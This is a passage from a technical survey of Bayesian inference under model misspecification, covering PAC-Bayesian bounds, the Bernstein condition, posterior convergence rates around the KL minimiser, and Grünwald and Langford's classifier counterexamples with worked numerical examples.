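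This bounds the expected posterior average of $D_{1/2}(P,P_\theta)$, and hence that of squared Hellinger distance. If the density of $P$ is at most 100 times that of every $P_\theta$, multiplying by $2+\log100$ gives a bound of about 0.009 nats on the expected posterior-averaged KL risk.

The bound on the information complexity holds in every sample, so a 95% guarantee adds only $3/(\eta n)=0.0006$, giving bounds of 0.0020 on the annealed risk and 0.013 on the KL risk. For comparison, suppose all the densities lie between 0.1 and 10, so that the ratios are at most 100. The log-loss then spans an interval of length 4.6, and the bound from Hoeffding's inequality allows a gap of 0.10 between the expected loss and the smallest sample loss.

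### Catoni's localised bounds

When the parameter is continuous, the KL penalty adds a logarithmic factor to the bound. In the $N(\theta,1)$ example with truth and prior both $N(0,1)$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\eta=1/2$, the best normal $q$ gives a bound of about 0.0017 on the expected KL risk. The exact value is 0.00015. Most of the gap is a factor of $\log(\eta n)\approx8.5$, which arises because the posterior is much narrower than the prior.

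In *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, Catoni (2007) removed this factor by changing the prior in the analysis but not the posterior. Zhang's proof requires only that $\pi$ not depend on the sample, so $\pi$ may depend on the unknown $P$. Catoni multiplies the original prior by $\exp\{-\beta R(\theta)\}$, which concentrates it near the best parameter. In the normal example, a flat prior and $\beta=\eta n$ give $N(\mu,1/(\eta n))$, which has the same width as the posterior. The expected divergence between the two is $\eta s^2/2$ at every sample size, and the information complexity is exactly $1/(2\eta n)$. Dividing this by $1-\eta s^2$ gives a KL bound of 0.0002 in the example.

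Because $R(\theta)$ is unknown in practice, Catoni also derives upper bounds on the localised divergence that use only the sample. He warns that such refinements often have larger constants and advises practitioners with small samples to try the simplest bounds first. Zhang obtains the same improvement by adding a correction term to his inequality.

### The Bernstein condition

Catoni's monograph also shows that bounded losses can give a rate of $1/n$. If $\rho$ puts all its probability on classification rules that make no mistakes on the sample, their average error rate on new data is at most $1-\exp\{-(\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)+t)/n\}$ with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$. For $\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, this bound is 0.013 at 95% confidence, while McAllester's 2003 bound is 0.105. The improvement is possible because a loss of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so its variance is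 at most its mean and is small when the error rate is low.

The Bernstein condition extends this idea to other losses. It requires a constant $B$ such that, for every member of the model,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L_\theta^2]\le B\,\mathbb{E}_P[L_\theta]=B\,R(\theta).$$

Near-optimal members must then have losses that hardly differ from those of $\theta^*$, instead of losses that differ a lot but cancel on average. Suppose also that no member ever beats $\theta^*$ by more than $b$ at a single observation, so $L_\theta\ge-b$, and choose $\eta\le1/b$. For $u\ge-1$ we have $e^{-u}\le1-u+u^2$. Putting $u=\eta L_\theta$ and taking expectations gives

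$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\eta L_\theta}\big]\le1-\eta R(\theta)+\eta^2B\,R(\theta).$$

Since $-\log(1-x)\ge x$, it follows that $A_\eta(\theta)\ge(1-\eta B)R(\theta)$. If $\eta$ is also at most $1/(2B)$, the annealed risk is at least half the excess KL risk, and Zhang's inequality becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta}R(\theta)\big]\le2\min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[R(\theta)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)}{\eta n}\Big\}.$$

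For $M$ members with equal prior probabilities, the right-hand side is at most $2\log M/(\eta n)$. This bound shrinks as $1/n$ with a learning rate that stays fixed as $n$ grows, whether or not the model is correct. In the example with 1,000 densities, if the log-ratios between them are at most $\log100$ in absolute value, the sharper variance bound for correct models gives $B=5.9$. The largest permitted learning rate is then 0.085, and the bound is 0.016 nats instead of 0.009. The bound is larger partly because its proof does not assume that the model contains the truth.

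When the model is wrong, both $B$ and the largest safe learning rate depend on $P$. Syring and Martin (2021), in *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses*, consider the same problem for general losses and suggest letting $\eta$ shrink slowly as $n$ grows, so that it eventually falls below any fixed limit.

A weaker version of the condition requires $\mathbb{E}_P[L_\theta^2]\le B\,R(\theta)^\kappa$ for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The average excess loss over $n$ observations then has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{B R(\theta)^\kappa/n}$. This bound equals the mean excess loss $R(\theta)$ when $R(\theta)=(B/n)^{1/(2-\kappa)}$, which suggests the rate $n^{-1/(2-\kappa)}$. Grünwald and Mehta obtain this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for simple models with $\eta$ proportional to $n^{-(1-\kappa)/(2-\kappa)}$. At $\kappa=1$ the rate is $1/n$ and $\eta$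 is constant. At $\kappa=0$, where the condition only bounds the second moment, both the rate and $\eta$ are of order $n^{-1/2}$, as in the bounds for arbitrary bounded losses.

### A coin with two wrong candidates

Bounded log-loss does not guarantee a useful $B$ when the model is wrong. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability $1/2+\delta$, where $\delta$ is small and positive, and the model contains only the probabilities $1/4$ and $3/4$. The KL minimiser is $3/4$. The excess loss of $1/4$ is $\log3$ for heads and $-\log3$ for tails, so

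$$\mathbb{E}_P[L]=2\delta\log3,\qquad\mathbb{E}_P[L^2]=(\log3)^2,\qquad B=\frac{\log3}{2\delta}.$$

The likelihoods of the two members never differ by more than a factor of 3. But as $\delta$ approaches zero, $B$ grows without limit and the largest safe learning rate shrinks in proportion to $\delta$.

For $\delta=0.01$, $B$ is about 55 and the excess KL risk of choosing $1/4$ is 0.022 nats. Over $n$ tosses, the total excess loss has mean $0.02\,n\log3$ and standard deviation of about $\sqrt n\log3$. At 2,500 tosses, the mean is one standard deviation above zero, and the posterior still favours the wrong value in about 15% of samples. This share falls to about 2% at about 10,000 tosses, when the mean is two standard deviations above zero. Similarly, the Bernstein bound at $\eta=1/(2B)$ falls below 0.022, the excess risk of always choosing the worse value, only after about 7,000 tosses.

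For any fixed $\delta>0$ the posterior concentrates on $3/4$ as $n$ grows, but no multiple of $1/n$ bounds the risk for all values of $\delta$ at once. With 10,000 tosses and $\delta=0.005$, the posterior puts more weight on the worse value in about 16% of samples, and the expected posterior-averaged risk at $\eta=1$ is about 0.0017. With a million tosses and $\delta=0.0005$, that risk is about 0.00017, so a hundred times as much data reduces it only tenfold, which is the $n^{-1/2}$ rate again.

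At $\delta=0$ no finite $B$ exists, and the log-odds follow a symmetric random walk, as they did for the fair coin with candidates 0.2 and 0.8. At any fixed learning rate, the posterior therefore swings forever between near certainty in $1/4$ and near certainty in $3/4$, while its excess KL risk stays at zero.

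## 2006–2015: Convergence rates when the model is wrong

Zhang's inequality bounds the excess KL risk in a wrong model only if the learning rate $\eta$ is low enough, but most Bayesians use the ordinary posterior, which has $\eta=1$. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the tests of Schwartz and of Ghosal and colleagues to prove convergence rates for this posterior around the KL minimiser. Every posterior in this section has $\eta=1$ until the discussion of dependent data. The power $\alpha$ appears only in the proofs.

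### The theorem and its two conditions

Let $P^*$ be the KL minimiser and $p^*$ its density. Assume that $\mathrm{KL}(P,P^*)$ is finite, as is $\mathbb{E}_P[p_\theta/p^*]$ for every member. Let $\varepsilon_n\to0$ with $n\varepsilon_n^2\to\infty$, and let $d$ measure distance between members.

1. **Prior mass:** $\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_P[L_\theta]\le\varepsilon_n^2,\ \mathbb{E}_P[L_\theta^2]\le\varepsilon_n^2\big)\ge e^{-Cn\varepsilon_n^2}$, where $L_\theta=\log(p^*/p_\theta)$ is the excess loss.
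2. **Entropy:** for every $\varepsilon>\varepsilon_n$, at most $e^{n\varepsilon_n^2}$ convex sets of distributions cover the members with $\varepsilon<d(P_\theta,P^*)<2\varepsilon$, and every density $q$ in these sets satisfies
$$\sup_{0<\alpha<1}-\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[(q/p^*)^\alpha\big]\ge\frac{\varepsilon^2}4.$$

Then, for a large enough constant $M$, the expected posterior probability of members with $d(P_\theta,P^*)\ge M\varepsilon_n$ tends to zero.

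The prior-mass condition is the same as for correct models, except that $P^*$ replaces the true distribution while expectations are still taken under $P$. The lower bound on the posterior's denominator therefore has the same proof.

The entropy condition is new. For a member $p_\theta$, the quantity $-\log\mathbb{E}_P[(p_\theta/p^*)^\alpha]$ is $\alpha$ times Zhang's annealed risk at $\alpha$. Zhang's inequality is useful only if the annealed risk is positive at the posterior's learning rate. The entropy condition needs it to be positive only at some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which may differ between members, but it also requires that the model not be too rich.

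### Tests against measures that are not probability distributions

Schwartz's change of expectation from $P$ to $P_\theta$ requires a correct model. With $p^*$ in the denominator of the likelihood ratios, the same step gives, for a test $\phi_n$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[(1-\phi_n)\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{p_\theta(X_i)}{p^*(X_i)}\Big]=\int(1-\phi_n)\,dQ_\theta^n,\qquad q_\theta=\frac{p\,p_\theta}{p^*}.$$

The total mass of $Q_\theta$ is $\mathbb{E}_P[p_\theta/p^*]$, which exceeds 1 in the normal example with true variance 4. The mass for $n$ observations is the $n$-th power of this number, so an ordinary test with small errors under $P$ and $P_\theta$ may still leave the integral very large, and the proof needs tests of $P$ against $Q_\theta$ instead.

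For a single $\theta$, such a test rejects $P$ when the product of the ratios $p_\theta/p^*$ exceeds 1. A number $x>1$ satisfies $1\le x^\alpha$, and a number $x\le1$ satisfies $x\le x^\alpha$. Both errors of the test are therefore at most

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(p_\theta/p^*)^\alpha\big]\Big)^n.$$

This bound is useful if some $\alpha$ makes the expectation smaller than 1. If $p_\theta$ is positive wherever $P$ puts mass and $\mathbb{E}_P[p_\theta/p^*]$ is finite, the expectation is a convex function of $\alpha$ that equals 1 at $\alpha=0$ and has slope $-\mathbb{E}_P[L_\theta]$ there. So if the excess KL risk is positive, the expectation is below 1 for small $\alpha$, even if it is far above 1 at $\alpha=1$. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that their entropy condition can hold only if $P^*$ is a KL minimiser.

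In the model $N(\theta,1)$ with data from $N(\mu,s^2)$, the expectation is

$$\exp\big\{-\tfrac12\alpha(1-\alpha s^2)(\theta-\mu)^2\big\}.$$

When $s^2=4$ and the parameter is one unit from $\mu$, the expected value of the likelihood ratio raised to the power $\alpha$ is 1.28 for $\alpha=1/2$, the power that corresponds to Hellinger distance. This is above 1, so that power gives no useful bound. The best choice is $\alpha=1/8$, which gives 0.969 and an error bound of $e^{-n/32}$. When $s^2=1$, the best bound is $e^{-n/8}$. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes 148 observations when the model is wrong and 37 when it is correct, a factor of four that matches the ratio of the variances.

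Heavy tails can make the theorem's condition fail for every $\alpha$. If the data follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, $\mathbb{E}_P[(p_\theta/p^*)^\alpha]$ is infinite for every $\alpha>0$ and every $\theta\ne\theta^*$. The posterior under a flat prior is still $N(\bar x,1/n)$ and still converges to the mean, so the condition is stronger than convergence requires. But the sample mean has an error of order $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$, slightly worse than the usual $1/\sqrt n$.

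### Why convex models are easier

A model is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Take any member $P_\theta$ and move from $P^*$ towards it along the line segment of mixtures $(1-\lambda)p^*+\lambda p_\theta$. All of these belong to the model, so none has a smaller KL divergence from $P$ than $P^*$ does:

$$f(\lambda)=-\mathbb{E}_P\log\Big(1+\lambda\Big(\frac{p_\theta}{p^*}-1\Big)\Big)\ge0\quad\text{for }0\le\lambda\le1,\qquad f(0)=0.$$

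A function that starts at zero and never becomes negative cannot have a negative slope at the start. The slope of $f$ at zero is $1-\mathbb{E}_P[p_\theta/p^*]$, and hence

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\frac{p_\theta}{p^*}\Big]\le1.$$

Correct models satisfy this inequality automatically. In a convex model the minimality of $P^*$ provides it even if the model is wrong. The measure $Q_\theta$ then has mass at most 1, and the power $\alpha=1/2$ always works, because

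$$1-\mathbb{E}_P\sqrt{p_\theta/p^*}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\big(1-\sqrt{p_\theta/p^*}\big)^2\Big].$$

The right-hand side is half a squared Hellinger distance in which each outcome has weight $p/p^*$. Kleijn and van der Vaart can therefore replace their unusual entropy condition with an ordinary count of balls in this weighted distance.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the model contains every probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The minimiser is 0.8, and $\mathbb{E}_P[p_\theta/p^*]=0.5+0.625\,\theta$, which reaches 1 only at $\theta=0.8$. If the coin is instead fair and the model contains only 0.2 and 0.8, the expected ratio of one's likelihood to the other's is 2.125.

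Most parametric families are not convex. For example, a mixture of two different normal distributions is not normal. Adding all the mixtures to the model would change the target. For data from $N(\mu,4)$, the KL minimiser in the model $N(\theta,1)$ is $N(\mu,1)$, but the enlarged model contains $N(\mu,4)$ itself.

Statisticians fit such mixtures deliberately. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider mixtures of normal densities with variance 1, whose means follow an unknown distribution on a bounded interval. Their prior for this distribution is a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions. The posterior approaches the best mixture at the rate $(\log n)/\sqrt n$ if $p/p^*$ is bounded. This assumption requires the true density to have tails about as light as the model's. It rules out $N(\mu,4)$, because every mixture with means in a bounded interval has much lighter tails.

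### A proof without tests

Lian, in *On rates of convergence for posterior distributions under misspecification*, replaced the tests with a recursion that Stephen Walker had used for correct models. Let $A$ be a convex set of densities, and let $N_n$ be the part of the posterior's numerator that comes from $A$:

$$N_n=\int_A\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{p_\theta(X_i)}{p^*(X_i)}\,d\pi(\theta),\qquad N_{n+1}=N_n\,\frac{q_n(X_{n+1})}{p^*(X_{n+1})}.$$

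Here $q_n$ is the predictive mixture of the posterior restricted to $A$. It lies in $A$ because $A$ is convex. If $\mathbb{E}_P[(q/p^*)^\alpha]\le e^{-\delta}$ for every $q$ in $A$, each new observation multiplies the mean of $N_n^\alpha$ by at most $e^{-\delta}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[N_n^\alpha]\le\pi(A)^\alpha e^{-n\delta}.$$

By Markov's inequality, $N_n$ exceeds $e^{-n\delta/2}$ with probability at most $e^{-n\delta/2}$. The denominator stays above $e^{-n\delta/4}$ for all large $n$ by Schwartz's argument, so the posterior probability of $A$ tends to zero.

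Lian obtained nearly the same rates as the testing proof, under the slightly stronger assumption that the same $\alpha$ works for all members, and knew of no example in which the difference matters. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2015), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use the same kind of induction and simplify its condition. They show that a single suitable $\alpha$ exists for a convex set whenever the excess KL risk is above some fixed positive number throughout the set. The posterior probability of the set then tends to 0 with probability 1, provided that, for every $\varepsilon>0$, the prior gives positive total probability to the members of the model with excess KL risk below $\varepsilon$, a condition known as KL support.

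The members far from $P^*$ seldom form a convex set, so the proof has to cover them with convex pieces. If this takes infinitely many pieces, the sum of their posterior probabilities may not be small. In 2013, Pierpaolo De Blasi and Stephen Walker gave conditions for Hellinger consistency that restrict the prior instead of the number of pieces. In the version that Ramamoorthi and colleagues prove, small balls $B_1,B_2,\dots$ cover the distant members and $\sum_j\pi(B_j)^\alpha$ must be finite. This condition is harder to meet when $\alpha$ is small. If $\pi(B_j)$ falls like $1/j^3$, for example, the sum is finite at $\alpha=1/2$ but infinite at $\alpha=1/4$. When the model is wrong, $\alpha$ often has to be small, so the prior must have less mass spread over remote members.

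### Close in KL divergence, far as distributions

KL support does not guarantee that the posterior approaches $P^*$ as a distribution. Ramamoorthi and colleagues give two examples.

In one example, the data are uniform on $(0,1)$ and $P^*$ is uniform on $(0,2)$. The other members have density $b_k$ on $(0,1)$, with $b_k$ rising to $1/2$, and put the rest of their probability on $(1,1.5)$. Their excess KL risk, $\log\{1/(2b_k)\}$, tends to zero, but they never come close to $P^*$ because they still differ from it on $(1,2)$, where no observations fall.

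The other example gives $P^*$ plenty of near neighbours, and the posterior still avoids them. The truth lies on $(0,1)$ and puts so much mass near 1 that the largest of $n$ observations is usually within $2e^{-n}$ of 1. The model has two kinds of members:

- $g_a$ has density $1/2$ on $[0,a]$, zero between $a$ and 1, and the rest of its mass on $[1,2]$. At $a=1$ it is the KL minimiser, the uniform distribution on $[0,2]$.
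- $f_k$ has density $1/2-1/k$ on $[0,1]$ and puts the rest of its mass on the single point $k$, for $k=3,4,\dots$

Every $g_a$ with $a$ below the largest observation has likelihood zero, and the rest usually have prior probability below $e^{-n}/2$. The likelihood of $f_k$ is still $(1-2/k)^n$ times that of $P^*$. With the paper's priors and 20 observations, the posterior odds in favour of the $f_k$ exceed 100,000 to 1 in more than 99% of samples.

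These failures are less serious in terms of KL risk than they look, because in both examples the posterior concentrates on members of the model whose excess KL risk tends to zero. In the second example, however, the posterior-averaged risk is infinite at every sample size, because the $g_a$ with $a<1$ that the data have not ruled out have infinite KL risk and small but positive posterior probability.

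Bounded likelihood ratios do not rule out such behaviour. According to a corollary in the paper by Ramamoorthi and colleagues, a uniform bound on $|\log(p_\theta/p^*)|$ is enough to separate distant members from $P^*$, but a coin model is a counterexample. The coin is fair, and the model contains the heads probability $3/4$ and the values $1/4-1/k$ for $k=5,6,\dots$ The unique KL minimiser is $3/4$, and all the log-ratios are below 2.8 in absolute value. The other members have excess KL risk of only about $4/(3k)$. If $3/4$ has half the prior mass and the others share the rest in proportion to $1/k^2$, the posterior favours values near $1/4$ in nearly half of all large samples. The proof of the corollary uses the inequality $e^t-1<2t$, which is false for negative $t$. The missing assumption is a Bernstein condition, which fails here because, as $k$ grows, the mean excess loss vanishes while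 its second moment stays near $(\log3)^2\approx1.2$.

Sriram and Ramamoorthi (2014), in *Posterior consistency in misspecified models for i.n.i.d response*, replace the convexity assumption in parametric models with a compact parameter set and continuous expected likelihood ratios. For $\theta$ near some $\theta_1$, they write $p_\theta/p^*$ as $(p_{\theta_1}/p^*)(p_\theta/p_{\theta_1})$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then shows that a whole neighbourhood of $\theta_1$ is nearly as easy to reject as $\theta_1$ itself. Because the parameter set is compact, finitely many such neighbourhoods cover it. Compactness also excludes the coin model above, which does not contain its limit, $1/4$.

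They apply this to estimating a quantile, such as the median or the 90th percentile, with a likelihood whose log-loss penalises errors above and below at separate constant rates. If the parameter interval is compact and the true density is positive and continuous at the true quantile, the posterior concentrates around that quantile, whatever the density's shape elsewhere. The result extends to quantiles that depend on covariates, provided that the fraction of observations in each region of covariate values stays bounded away from zero.

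### Regression with the wrong error distribution

The practical payoff of the 2006 theorem is in regression. Suppose $Y=f_0(X)+e$, where the error $e$ is independent of $X$ and has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The statistician puts a prior on the function $f$ and assumes that the errors are $N(0,1)$. If $f_0$ belongs to the model, then $f^*=f_0$ and

$$L_f=\tfrac12(f-f_0)^2(X)-e\,(f-f_0)(X),\qquad\mathbb{E}_P[L_f]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-f_0)^2(X)\big].$$

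The KL minimiser has the correct regression function even though its error distribution is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that the posterior converges to this minimiser, much as least squares can estimate the regression function without normal errors. If $f_0$ lies outside a closed convex class of functions, the target is the member of the class with the smallest mean squared distance from $f_0$.

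Their proof assumes that all the functions are bounded by one constant $b$. This assumption supplies the Bernstein condition, since

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L_f^2]=\tfrac14\mathbb{E}[(f-f_0)^4]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-f_0)^2]\le2(b^2+\sigma^2)\,\mathbb{E}_P[L_f].$$

The proof also needs $\mathbb{E}[e^{t|e|}]$ to be finite for every $t$, so that one small $\alpha$ works for all functions. Normal errors of any variance satisfy this condition, but Laplace errors, with density $\frac12e^{-|x|}$, do not.

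A statistician who expects heavy tails can assume Laplace errors in the model. The log-loss is then the absolute error plus a constant, and the target $f^*$ is the median regression function. The log-ratio of the densities for $f$ and $f^*$ is at most $|f-f^*|\le2b$, so the proof requires no exponential moments. It does require the excess risk to grow at least quadratically near the target, which holds if the errors have positive density around their median. For t-distributed errors with two degrees of freedom, shifting the function by a constant $\nu$ gives an excess KL risk of $\sqrt{2+\nu^2}-\sqrt2$, or 0.086 at $\nu=0.5$. Kleijn and van der Vaart say this case needs no tail conditions, but their general theorem still requires a finite $\mathrm{KL}(P,P^*)$, which rules out Cauchy errors.

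For normal regression with $f_0$ in the model, the theorem applies directly to KL risk, because its distance is the root mean square of $f-f_0$. The excess KL risk of any member is at most $2b^2$. The small posterior mass left on members far from $f_0$ therefore adds little to the posterior-averaged risk, which is of order $\varepsilon_n^2$ with probability tending to 1 if $n\varepsilon_n^2$ is at least a large multiple of $\log n$.

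The assumptions for correct and wrong models compare as follows.

| | Correct model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The truth $P$ | The KL minimiser $P^*$, with $\mathrm{KL}(P,P^*)$ finite |
| Prior mass | At least $e^{-Cn\varepsilon_n^2}$ near $P$ | The same near $P^*$, with expectations under $P$ |
| Mean likelihood ratio | $\mathbb{E}_P[p_\theta/p]\le1$ always | $\mathbb{E}_P[p_\theta/p^*]$ must be finite, and is at most 1 in convex models |
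| Richness of the model | Number of members $\varepsilon_n$ apart in Hellinger distance | Number of convex sets on which some power $\alpha$ separates every density from $p^*$ |
| Tests | $P$ against $P_\theta$ | $P$ against the measure with density $p\,p_\theta/p^*$ |
| Distance in the conclusion | Hellinger | Depends on the model: weighted Hellinger if convex, root mean square in regression |

Kleijn and van der Vaart knew of no accepted definition of an optimal convergence rate when the model is wrong. For smooth parametric models, a refined version of their theorem gives the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate for the parameter.

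### The shape of the posterior

A Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the shape of the posterior in large samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart published one for wrong parametric models in 2012. Let $V$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathrm{KL}(P,P_\theta)$ at $\theta^*$, and let $J$ be the covariance matrix, under $P$, of the gradient of $\log p_\theta$ at $\theta^*$. If the model is smooth near an interior $\theta^*$, $V$ is invertible and the posterior concentrates at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, then the posterior approaches

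$$N\Big(\hat\theta,\ \frac{V^{-1}}n\Big),\qquad\text{while}\qquad\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{V^{-1}JV^{-1}}n,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the maximum likelihood estimate. In a correct model $J=V$ and the two covariance matrices agree. In a wrong model the posterior still has the right centre, but its spread generally differs from the sampling variability of that centre.

For $N(\theta,1)$ with true variance 4, the KL divergence has second derivative $V=1$, and the gradient $X-\mu$ has variance $J=4$. The theorem therefore gives a posterior variance of $1/n$ and a sampling variance of $4/n$, matching the earlier exact calculation. If the true variance is instead $1/4$, the posterior is twice as wide as it should be.

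Near $\theta^*$ the excess KL risk is about $\frac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top V(\theta-\theta^*)$. If averages under the posterior also converge, the expected posterior-averaged risk with $d$ parameters is therefore about

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(V^{-1}J)+d}{2n}.$$

For the normal example this is $5/(2n)$, the exact value. Misspecification changes the constant but not the $1/n$ rate.

The posterior can fail to be approximately normal if $\theta^*$ lies on the boundary of the parameter set. Kleijn and van der Vaart take data from $N(0,1)$ and the model $N(\theta,1)$ with $\theta\ge1$, so that $\theta^*=1$. The excess KL risk is $\frac12(\theta^2-1)$, which rises linearly from the boundary, and the posterior of $\theta-1$ is close to an exponential distribution with mean $1/n$. The parameter therefore converges at the rate $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, but the posterior average of the excess KL risk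 is still about $1/n$, as in the correct, unrestricted normal model.

### Dependent data and models with no best member

All these theorems assume that the observations are independent and that the model has a best member. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (Mildner, 2026) drops both assumptions and allows general losses and learning rates $\eta_n$ that change with $n$. For log-loss, the risk of a member is the limit, as $n$ grows, of the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of $n$ observations and the member's, divided by $n$. The target is the infimum of this risk over the model, ignoring sets of prior probability zero. It is well defined even if no member attains it or the prior excludes the best members. In the boundary example, removing $\theta=1$ leaves a model with no KL minimiser, but the infimum is still $1/2$.

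By the theorem, for rates with $\varepsilon_n\to0$ and $n\eta_n\varepsilon_n\to\infty$, the posterior probability of members whose risk is within $M\varepsilon_n$ of the infimum tends to 1 with probability 1. The result concerns KL risk rather than Hellinger distance, but it does not bound the posterior-averaged risk.

The main conditions concern prior mass near the infimum and the gap between average loss and risk. Among members whose risk is about $j\varepsilon_n$ above the infimum, those whose average loss on the sample is below their risk by more than a fixed fraction of $j\varepsilon_n$ must have very small total prior probability. Earlier proofs derived this kind of control from tests or moments, but here the user has to verify it for each model.

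Mildner subtracts the true distribution's loss from every loss, because a minimiser may not exist. For independent data and a wrong model, this adds the average of $\log(p/p^*)$ to the loss of every member. The added term cancels from the posterior but not from the theorem's conditions, and it fluctuates by order $1/\sqrt n$. In the normal example with variance 4 and $n=10{,}000$, its standard deviation is 0.021, while the expected posterior-averaged risk is 0.00025. In this form, the theorem cannot give a rate much faster than $1/\sqrt n$ for that example. If a minimiser exists, subtracting its loss instead removes the fluctuation, and Mildner notes that the results do not depend on measuring losses relative to the truth.

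The paper also reports a counterexample to the convergence-rate theorem in Cosma Shalizi's 2009 work on Bayesian updating with dependent data. The paper's own main application uses the Wasserstein distance between a candidate distribution and the observed frequencies instead of log-loss. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The theorem covers data such as the even process, a random binary sequence in which zeros come in runs of even length, so no fixed number of past values is enough to predict the next one.

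## 2007–2017: Cases in which the posterior misses the best model

In most earlier counterexamples for wrong models, the posterior still moved to members with little excess KL risk. Peter Grünwald and two co-authors found cases where most of the posterior goes to members with a large excess KL risk, even though the prior gives the KL minimiser itself a substantial probability.

### An endless list of classifiers

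Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved such a result for classification. Each observation is a pair $(X,Y)$ in which the label $Y$ is 0 or 1, and a classifier $c$ predicts the label $c(X)$. To apply Bayes' rule, they turn classifiers into distributions by adding a noise rate $r$. The member $(c,r)$ gives probability $1-r$ to the label $c(X)$ and $r$ to the other label, whatever the value of $X$. For a classifier with error rate $e$ the best noise rate is $e$ itself, and the expected log-loss is then the binary entropy

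$$H(e)=-e\log e-(1-e)\log(1-e).$$

This increases with $e$ up to $1/2$, so the KL minimiser is the classifier with the lowest error rate, paired with that rate.

In their construction, $X$ is an infinite sequence of binary features, and classifier $c_k$ outputs feature $k$. The best classifier, $c_0$, has an error rate of, say, 0.2. All the others have an error rate of 0.3, because a random 60% of the observations are hard, and on these each classifier except $c_0$ is correct with probability 1/2, independently of the others. On the remaining 40%, which are easy, every classifier is correct. The prior may give $c_0$ any probability strictly between 0 and 1, but the probability it gives $c_k$ must fall slowly with $k$, roughly like $1/k$. The prior for the noise rate can be uniform.

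A sample of size $n$ contains about $0.6n$ hard observations. A given bad classifier classifies all of them correctly with probability $2^{-0.6n}$, so one of the first $2^{0.6n}$ or so probably does. That classifier has prior probability of about $2^{-0.6n}$, and with a noise rate near zero its likelihood is close to 1. The best classifier, $c_0$, is wrong on a fifth of the sample, so its likelihood is at most about $2^{-0.722n}$, since $H(0.2)$ is 0.722 bits. Up to smaller factors, the posterior odds against $c_0$ are therefore $2^{0.122n}$. The bad classifier is no better than chance on new hard observations and soon makes mistakes, but by then others further down the list fit all the data so far.

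The theorem holds for any lowest error rate $\mu$ between 0 and $1/2$. For any $\mu'$ from $\mu$ up to $H(\mu)/2$, measured in bits, there is a distribution under which the most probable classifier has error rate $\mu'$ with probability at least $1-3e^{-2\sqrt n}$ for all large $n$. With $\mu=0.2$, this error rate can come close to 0.36. The full posterior classifies by a weighted vote, and Grünwald and Langford used a modified construction to show that the vote's error rate can reach about 0.259. They suspected that the limit for the vote is also 0.36. They also proved that, for any distribution, the vote's long-run error rate is at most $H(\mu)$, which is 0.29 for $\mu=0.05$.

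A steeper prior reduces the problem but does not rule it out. If the prior falls like $1/k^d$, the limit becomes $H(\mu)/(2d)$, which still exceeds $\mu$ when $\mu$ is small enough. The problem can also occur when the model is only slightly wrong, because the smallest KL divergence from $P$ can be any positive number.

The sample contains enough information to find $c_0$. Choosing the classifier with the lowest Hoeffding bound for countable classes, with $t=\log n$, gives an error rate that converges to 0.2. A correct model would also avoid the problem. If the noise rate takes only countably many values, each with positive prior probability, the model is countable and Doob's theorem applies without an exceptional set. The failure comes from assuming the same noise rate for every $X$ when some observations are harder than others.

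The posterior's KL risk even increases as data accumulate. The classifiers it favours have made almost no mistakes on the training data, so their noise rates are of order $1/n$. They are wrong on 30% of new data, and each mistake incurs a log loss of about $\log n$ nats. The posterior-averaged risk therefore grows roughly like $0.3\log n$.

### Hypercompression

How can Bayes' rule favour such members when it rewards good prediction? Write $\bar p_{i-1}$ for the predictive mixture after $i-1$ observations. The product of these mixtures' densities at successive observations is the likelihood averaged over the prior. At $\eta=1$ the information complexity from Zhang's inequality is therefore

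$$\mathrm{IC}_1(\pi_1)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{p_{\theta^*}(X_i)}{\bar p_{i-1}(X_i)},$$

the average excess log-loss of predicting each observation with the current mixture. The prior-mass condition keeps its expected value small even in a wrong model, a bound that Grünwald and van Ommen trace to a 1998 result of Andrew Barron's.

The bound limits the average only from above. In a correct or convex model, no mixture has a lower expected log-loss than $\theta^*$, so every term has a non-negative mean and most of these means must be small. In a wrong model that is not convex, the means can be negative. Grünwald and van Ommen call a negative sum hypercompression. Since $-\log p(x)$ is the length of a code for $x$, a negative sum means that the mixture compresses the data further than the best member of the model does.

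Grünwald and Langford give a small example with three classifiers. For each observation, one of the three, chosen at random, is right. The other two share a single coin toss, so they are both right or both wrong. Each classifier has an error rate of $1/3$, and the best member of the model has an expected log-loss of $H(1/3)=0.637$ nats. Now set all three noise rates to 0.1, which is far too confident. Each member alone then has a log-loss of 0.838. But an equal mixture of the three gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 when all are right and 0.367 when only one is, and its expected log-loss is

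$$-\tfrac12\log0.9-\tfrac12\log0.367=0.554.$$

The posterior-averaged risk of this mixture is 0.201 and its predictive risk is $-0.082$. Each of its three members is worse than the best model, but together they predict better than that model because they seldom fail together.

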